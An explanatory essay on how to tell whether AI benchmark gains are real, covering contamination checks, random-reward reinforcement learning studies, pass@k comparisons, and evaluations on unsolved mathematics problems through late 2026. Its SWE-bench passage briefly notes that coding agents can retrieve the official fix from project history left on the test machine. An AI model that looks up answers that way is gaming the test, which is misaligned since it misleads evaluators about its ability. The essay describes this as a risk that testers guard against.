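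Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 13.1 points above the 80.8% scored by its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's reference threshold removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, and the lead narrowed by at most 3.5 points. On Verified, that left a lead of at least 9.6 points, and the lead was also substantial at every other threshold. Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, but says Mythos Preview may well have memorised some of the harder tasks.

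This is a better test of a gain than probing for recall, because it treats the new and old models alike and gives a result in points. But it can miss leaks that don't look like copying. A model that has memorized only the name `edit_only` can write the rest of the fix differently, and a judge that compares whole fixes would probably pass it. Also removing the tasks with unstated requirements would address that.

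Coding benchmarks can also leak answers during the test, even if the model never saw them in training. According to *What's in a Benchmark?*, Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 fixes by an early GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench and found that in about a third of the cases, the problem description already contained the complete solution. Models can also look up the official fix if the project's later history is still on the test computer, so Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks internet access.

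### What a negative result is worth

A thorough search of the training data is the most informative test, if it looks for matches in meaning as well as wording and covers every stage of training. If such a search finds nothing, large-scale leakage of the test questions is unlikely. Few searches are this thorough. A search for exact copies would have missed most of the items in Olmo 3's data that were equivalent to test questions, and even a complete search can't cover what a teacher model learned from its own training data. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's report of the result unless the data is public.

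A negative result from a test based on token probabilities is very weak evidence that a reasoning model hasn't seen a question. The detector above catches 18% of seen questions and wrongly flags 5% of unseen ones. If a question had a 50% chance of having leaked, a negative result from this detector would lower that chance only to 46%. Detectors with an AUC near 50% would barely change it. Such tests are more useful on a base model, or on a version saved before reinforcement learning, so the fragility study recommends that developers release more intermediate versions.

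When testers can see only a model's answers, the strength of the evidence depends on the test. Failure to recall a question is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it, since the model may not try. In *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, leading models given the first third of a question usually made no faithful attempt to continue it. Indirect signs are also weak evidence. *DDBench* (2026), a test of repairing distributed computer systems, found that success hardly depended on how recent the fault was or how popular the project was. Of 204 successful fixes, 44 shared no line with the official one. The paper still says it can't rule out memorisation.

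If a model scores about as well on altered questions as on the originals, memory of particular items can't have added much more to its score than the margin of error. Testing the old and new models on a few hundred altered items would be enough to check a gain of 10 points. This result can't rule out a gain from training on very similar questions, which would raise scores on both the original and altered versions.

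## Separating what reinforcement learning added from what the model already had

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Even if a gain like this passes all the earlier checks, it has four possible explanations. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or to solve the same problems more reliably. It may only have learned to give its answers in the form the grader expects. Or training may have made it better at recalling test items from pre-training.

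These readings predict different results:

| Reading of the gain | Hundreds of attempts per question | Newly written problems | Better prompt for the base model | Random rewards in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problem-solving ability | Trained model stays ahead | Gain remains | Gain remains | No gain |
| More reliable use of existing ability | Base model catches up | Gain remains | Gain may shrink | Gain possible |
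| Adaptation to the answer format | Base model catches up | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain possible |
| Recall of seen items | Base model catches up | Gain disappears | Gain may shrink | Gain possible |

More than one reading can be right about the same gain.

### Training with random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps and varied what earned a reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

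| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | +24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a 50% chance for every answer) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. This didn't carry over to other model families. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random ones. The effect was also weaker on new problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

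Random rewards can teach a model something even though they favour right and wrong answers equally, so their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with clipping margins of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move to 0.4 or 0.6 before the clip takes effect. Above 0.6, the clip blocks further increases but not decreases, so the average push is downward. Below 0.4, the average push is upward. A token that starts at 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, so the clip can only push it upward. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model was already very likely to write.

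Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. Of the answers with code, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, to about 59.5%. That is roughly half of the 21.4-point gain.

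That calculation assumes that code improves answers, but the model may just have used code on easier questions. Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of code by making the untrained model open every answer by announcing a Python solution, which raised its score to 64.4%. The same opening cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding the use of an answer box no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still did, so code can't be the whole explanation. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance.

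The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training runs with random or wrong rewards as a routine control. If such a run produces most of a method's gain, the gain provides little evidence about the method.

### Completing questions from memory

Wu and colleagues argue that the random-reward gains came mainly from leaked test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each question and checked how often the model reproduced the rest exactly:

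| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Many of the missing endings are hard to guess, though some are easy. Given an even shorter opening, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B exactly reproduced the rest of the original question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect n-th power, and answered it correctly. Together with the zeros on the two newer tests, these results are strong evidence that MATH-500 was in the pre-training data.

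The model's recall of these questions is weaker evidence about the random-reward gain, because the model could already recall them before reinforcement learning began. Wu and colleagues add that on MATH-500, the model gave high probabilities to the numbers in its answers before and after training. But a model will also give high probabilities to numbers it has worked out rather than recalled.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that its random-reward experiments used training questions absent from the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. Contamination is still a concern, because the model could recall answers if the test questions had leaked into its training data.

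The truncation test works best on base models. Qwen3-14B-Base, from the next generation, completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions exactly, while the post-trained Qwen3-14B completed 7.4%. A low completion rate from a post-trained reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't trained on a benchmark's questions.

### A 22-point difference from the prompt

The untrained model's 49.4% was also a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official chat template (the markers and standard text placed around a user's question) and 72.2% without it. A base model has learned mostly from plain text, so the template is unfamiliar.

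Random rewards took the model to 70.8% and correct rewards to 78.5%. Compared with the 72.2% reached by changing only the prompt, correct rewards added about 6 points and random rewards added nothing. These figures are approximate because the two teams' test conditions differed slightly, but a change of prompt alone seems able to produce most of the 29-point gain from correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's team, reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default.

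In their review of low baselines, which discusses *Spurious Rewards*, Chandak and colleagues say that a trained model should at least beat its starting model prompted with a few worked examples. This is a modest requirement, since such a prompt requires no further training.

The prompt effect doesn't rule out recall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the truncated questions correctly without the template, but only 20.2% with it. Plain text resembles the web pages through which the questions probably entered the model's training data, so removing the template may improve recall as well as reasoning. Random rewards could do the same by moving the model back towards its earlier behaviour, much as post-training on clean data can restore recall of questions that leaked into earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead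 of reasoning.

Grading each answer twice, once strictly (it must be correct and in the trained format) and once leniently (format is ignored), helps separate format from reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) graded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way. A short run of reinforcement learning raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of answers in the right format from 9.2% to 53.3%, while the lenient score changed much less. They produced a similar effect without training by amplifying a few of the base model's internal features, mostly ones linked to formatting.

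After another 2,000 training steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training seemed to improve the reasoning. These percentages are consistent with a 120-question test, on which the rise would be only 13 more correct answers.

### Is arithmetic a fair substitute?

Wu and colleagues generated a new test, RandomCalculation, to rule out memorization. Each problem is a random expression built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, joined by one to twenty operations. In separate runs, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five operations and 700 with ten, and tested it on 300 other problems of each length.

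Exact answers often have many decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be paid. They used a graded reward instead, where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ the correct one and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

With correct rewards, the average reward rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. When Wu and colleagues reversed the reward, performance collapsed. They conclude that contamination explains the random-reward gains on MATH-500, because if the gains came from strong mathematical ability, that ability should have helped on clean problems too.

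Arithmetic is a poor substitute for competition mathematics. The hard part of a competition problem is usually finding a method, and random rewards may help by strengthening a good method that the model already favours. In RandomCalculation, the expression determines the method, so there is little preference for a good method to strengthen. The reward is also graded. An answer of 8,600 earns about 0.5 when the correct answer is 8,586, so part of the improvement may be better estimation. The small gains on AIME 2025 are more relevant evidence for contamination, although that test has only 30 problems.

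Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also give direct evidence, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, that contamination is not the full explanation. They trained intermediate versions of OLMo2-7B with random rewards and tested them on computer-generated arithmetic problems. In one experiment, each training prompt was an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a question. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training prompts contained no questions whose answers the model could have recalled, so the instruction must have drawn out behaviour that the random rewards then strengthened.

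The best run overstates the gain, because choosing it requires checking the answers. In a related experiment with 16 runs, the average gain was 13.7 points, while the best run gained 43.5, going from 13.5% to 57.0%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, still lists the cause of gains from random rewards as an open question, since the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. For Qwen on MATH-500, the prompt, leaked questions and the model's existing habits probably all contributed.

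### What the base model can do in 256 attempts

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 on fresh problems by adding new ability or by making a model use its existing ability more reliably, so the two are hard to tell apart. To separate them, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base and trained models up to 1,024 attempts per question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and often overtook them.

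In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 more than doubled while pass@256 barely changed, as we would expect if the model were using its existing abilities more reliably. By step 450, pass@256 had fallen by 5.2 points, more than twice the standard error even without pairing. The model had apparently stopped using some approaches that used to work occasionally.

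Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't extend the range of solvable problems and often narrows it. The first claim has better support than the second. Three of the six training algorithms they compared produced models that scored slightly above the base model's 69.1%. On MATH-500, all six did better than the base model, though all the scores were close to the ceiling.

The results for individual problems agree with the totals. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that another group had trained solved 19, all among those 23. Du and colleagues found the same on easier material, 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. When they gave the base model 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29.

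The method can detect new ability. The 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, which learned from R1's worked solutions, clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that a stronger teacher can pass on approaches the student would not have found alone.

### Lucky guesses at large k

With enough attempts, a model can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model probably benefits more from luck than one trained with reinforcement learning, because its answers vary more.

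Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing. They removed the 12 of 30 AIME 2024 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and saw a similar pattern on the remaining 18. They also read the successful solutions to the hardest problems, which were solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution on five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model had at least one on four of six.

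This check is small and may have been lenient. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 where the sum is 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The equation is also right, so the answer isn't a blind guess, but a strict reader would have failed the solution.

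Programming gives cleaner evidence than mathematics, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The curves looked much the same in both. In a published sample of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, one of which the starting model never solved.

Since users can rarely pick the right answer out of 256, a rise in pass@1 from 10% to 25% is valuable even if it adds no new ability. Pass@256 also can't distinguish a missing ability from one the model shows very rarely. If a model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, 256 attempts will include it only 2.5% of the time. Training that made the solution common would look like new ability, though the base model already had it.

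### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

The main objection to these results is that the training was too short or the tasks too familiar. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a method that trains for much longer, limits how far the model drifts and periodically resets the reference model. Its developers report that it produced solutions they couldn't obtain by sampling the base model, with the largest gains where the base model had struggled. Other work adds rewards for unlikely but correct answers, which counteracts GRPO's tendency to reinforce answers that are already probable, and reports broader results in theorem proving.

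Longer training gives rare solutions more chances to appear. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, which produced about 460,000 answers. If the model solved each question once in 10,000 attempts, those answers would include about 46 successes to learn from, and R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would include about 530. But longer training alone doesn't guarantee broader ability, since pass@256 kept falling throughout the 450 steps. Adding a small penalty for drift left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

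Scoring only the final answer may also hide progress. Tu and colleagues cite work that counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are valid, and the gains from reinforcement learning are often larger by that measure. This is consistent with some correct answers being lucky guesses, but the measure requires someone to judge the reasoning reliably.

### When new ability appears

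The dispute is difficult to settle with ordinary models because nobody outside the developer knows what their pre-training covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and they then applied GRPO to problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20. An attempt counted only if every step and the answer were correct, which largely removes lucky guesses.

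On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, the result depended on the training questions. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 points. The benefit disappeared when the training questions were too easy or much too hard.

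GRPO learns only from questions that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so new ability has to build on occasional successes. Once the model can handle problems with 14 operations, it is more likely to solve some that need 16. The ability gained here is combining known operations into longer chains. It counts as new by the pass@k standard, though whether to call it new is partly a matter of definition.

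The model also needs some earlier exposure to the material. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much pre-training data came from an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, and included only the simplest problems from that setting. With none or 0.1%, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting, but with 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

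*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning generalised to unfamiliar tasks when the preceding fine-tuning had taught separate basic skills, but not when the fine-tuning had taught complete solutions.

Mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training that uses more selective data, can provide this preparation. In the controlled study, adding it improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone, using the same amount of computation. Mao and colleagues found that gains in OLMo2-7B also depended on earlier training. Two versions of the model scored 3.5% on their arithmetic test, but after the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55% in their best runs. A model's score before reinforcement learning can therefore be a poor guide to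 how much it will gain.

### From small open models to frontier systems

Several of these findings should apply to models of any size. A poor prompt can lower any base model's score, and a question that the model never solves gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. How large each effect is in larger models is much less certain. Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, the random-reward studies mostly used 7 or 8 billion, and the controlled study used 100 million, while R1 has 671 billion. Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion about latent abilities to the amount of computation typical of open-source training.

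Recall and format are unlikely to be the main explanations for R1's gain over V3, because its lead grew on the new AIME 2025 problems and V3 had already learned to follow answer formats. R1-Zero started from a base model, so some of its early gain may have come from learning the format. It is less clear how much of either model's gain was new ability. R1-Zero trained on more than ten times as many answers as Yue and colleagues' model, which gave it more opportunity to build on rare successes, but their results don't show whether it did.

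In newer systems such as DeepSeek-V4, the training stages overlap so much that a gain over the base model can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues expected that training over many steps in an environment that responds to the model's actions might produce abilities that their single-answer experiments couldn't.

A developer could do much to separate what reinforcement learning added from what the model already had by publishing three more results on newly written problems: the base model's score with its best prompt, pass@k curves for the base and trained models up to several hundred attempts, and the score after training with random rewards.

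## Confirming a gain on problems with no published answer

A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found when its training ended. Testing on problems with no published answer therefore rules out leaked solutions, even reworded ones, without a search of the training data. If the model can search the web during the test, the answer must still be unpublished then.

The first thing to check is whether the problem really was open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. TechCrunch reported that month that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. The website that listed the problems as open hadn't recorded those papers.

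A model that solves an open problem may still have had a lot to build on. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Such a solution is real research, but weaker evidence of originality than a new theory would be. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* noted in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had so far applied known techniques.

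The model may also have been trained on the solution to a closely related problem, which leaves much less to work out. A person may have chosen a promising problem or suggested an approach. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, a colleague had suggested the problem to him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Finally, someone may have already solved all or part of the problem in an unpublished draft or talk.

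Novelty trades off against control. A new exam allows a fair comparison with people, but solving it requires little new mathematics. The proof of a famous conjecture is new, but it usually comes without a fixed budget, a list of failed attempts or an older model to compare with.

### Mathematical olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six new problems each year, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Contestants write full proofs, so correctly guessing a final answer earns little credit, unlike on AIME. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42.

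*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold medal standard at the 2025 olympiad. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. The olympiad's judges graded Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. Epoch AI notes that official grading needed no new marking scheme, because the judges had refined theirs on students' work over decades.

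Google DeepMind's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), also reports that the company prepared the model by giving it a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems and some general advice on olympiad questions. This preparation doesn't weaken the result as a measure of olympiad skill.

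The company's systems had scored 28 points the year before, so the gain was one problem, but this understates the improvement because the conditions also changed. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems ran for two to three days. In 2025, the model read the problems in English and finished within the students' time limit.

In July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100% at the maths olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. The olympiad can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score. It also tests a limited kind of originality, since the organisers choose problems that they have already solved and that a student can solve with school methods.

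A project called First Proof uses problems closer to research. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own work, with short proofs they had never published. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems in the second round, and at least one system passed on seven of them. Thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and two or three referees read each one. Every problem had a solution, so a failure was informative. With ten problems, though, the test can detect only large differences between systems.

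### Open problems that a program can check

Unsolved problems have no answer key, so Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems asks for objects that are hard to find but easy to check, such as whole numbers that solve a particular equation. A custom program, the verifier, tests whatever the model submits.

Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board sorted them into four tiers, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough". A problem in the lowest tier must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem, with a limit of one million output tokens per run and access to Python, a command line and web search. Epoch AI retires a problem once an AI system solves it, because a later solution would no longer be a discovery.

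The first problem that AI solved came from the mathematician Will Brian. It was a conjecture from a 2019 paper he wrote with Paul Larson, and the two had tried several times since to prove it. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the problem belonged to the lowest tier, and Brian had expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. He plans to write up the solution.

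The benchmark has a hidden ceiling, but for a different reason than the wrong answer keys in older tests. A program can confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so a perfect model might solve only 30 to 45 of the 50 problems.

OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers, the programs that mark answers automatically. Such programs are well suited to reinforcement learning, so a developer that has them could train a model directly on these problems. The model's solutions would still be new mathematics, but they would be poor evidence of how well it handles problems it hasn't practised.

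### Five models and 68 Erdős problems

FrontierMath Erdős accepts general proofs as well as checkable objects. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Each had to be interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To solve a task, the model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

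Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 of computation and 72 hours per attempt. The models had no internet access or human guidance, but they could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures. The older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, solved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

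A score of two against zero would normally be weak evidence that one model is better than another, and the 95% interval for Astra's success rate is wide, from about 0.4% to 10%. But the researchers repeated the attempts, and Astra disproved one conjecture in six out of six and proved the other in four out of four. Each of the other four models had failed once on both conjectures.

For the first conjecture, that makes six successes and four failures. If all ten attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all six successes going to Astra would have been 1 in 210. For the second conjecture, the chance is 1 in 70. Astra's advantage on these two conjectures is almost certainly real. The repeated attempts used varying budgets and settings, but every successful one on these two conjectures cost less than $300.

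With more computation, Astra solved three more conjectures, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. One of the three was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The problem is to find how small the largest number in a set can be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture in two of four attempts, once for $405 and once for $1,384. Its 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures all failed.

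These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes writing the proof in Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. The test is also free of contamination only for models trained before the solutions came out. To include later models, a tester has to remove the solved conjectures and compare all the models on the rest.

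### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published solutions to many open problems, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal frontier model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. That leaves little room for human guidance on individual problems, although OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

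*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the release. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 (9%). It counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000. The model solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. An earlier OpenAI announcement had implied a success rate of 45%, so the rate depends heavily on which problems are counted.

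Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. Each full solution on FrontierMath Erdős cost about $10,000. The two sets of problems probably differ in difficulty, so the agreement is only rough.

Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, and a small translation error can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by then and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

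### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how closely the count of prime numbers follows its expected pattern. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean code.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks:

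1. The statement is the one already in Mathlib, which experts in number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

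The proof is correct, and no copy of it can have been in Claude's training data. It is much harder to say how much of it came from Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right analogue. Near the end, Claude went far ahead of him. It suggested, among other things, applying a certain transformation about √X times in a row to handle a sum of length X, a step that he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

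Known methods and closely related results also contributed. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's, which proves the corresponding statement for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His timeline covers 41 days, starting with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in the same month, and human experts had already worked through that proof.

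In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 940-page draft proof without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Mowshowitz says the draft takes a distinct approach and is far from ready, so it is an unlikely source for Alpöge's proof.

The three largest sets of results from the autumn differ a great deal in what outsiders know about them:

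| Result | Human help | Computation | Problems tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | None during the attempts | At most $300 per problem in the main test | 68, with 2 solved |
| OpenAI's October release | Mostly one prompt per problem | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result | About 4,000, with 372 solved at least in part |
| Riemann hypothesis | Months of guidance by an expert | Undisclosed | One |

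The description of Alpöge's help comes from Quanta's reporting, which Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't said how much of Anthropic's computing power he used.

A single proof also has no baseline. The nearest thing to one is an attempt from the summer. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased Claude model to try the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it improved a long-standing bound on how many of the zeta function's zeros obey the hypothesis. Three months later, Claude succeeded. By then Alpöge had spent months guiding it, and other AI systems had published related results, so the improvement can't be credited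 to better training alone. Of this evidence, only FrontierMath Erdős ran older and newer models on the same open problems under the same rules.

### An enzyme that another team had already found

Unpublished work is the hardest kind of help to rule out, because outsiders can't search for it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. In early October, the new system's function was still unknown.

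Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), he did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them.

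If Anthropic is right about the transcripts, the overlap may be a coincidence, since two groups that search DNA databases for unusual relatives of CRISPR can easily find the same one. In that case, the Copenhagen team has priority, but Claude's result is still evidence of what the agents can do, because the answer never reached them. Mestre's explanation would matter more for measuring the model, because if biologists had told the agents where to look or which candidates to pursue, part of the achievement would belong to the biologists. The agents' instructions and a full record of the search would help settle this, but a search of the training data for published papers would not.

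OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, led to a similar dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, were working on a rival proof at the time. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof had spread among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all allegations. A Lean check can't show where a proof's ideas came from, because it tests only whether the proof is valid.

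### From exams to paid work

Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Tests of paid work provide direct evidence on this question.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video production. People judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high reasoning effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

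With 240 projects, the standard error of the newer score is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the rise. The rise supports the claim that AI systems have become far more useful for work that clients pay for, and that recent progress isn't confined to exams. The agents still fail on more than half of the projects.

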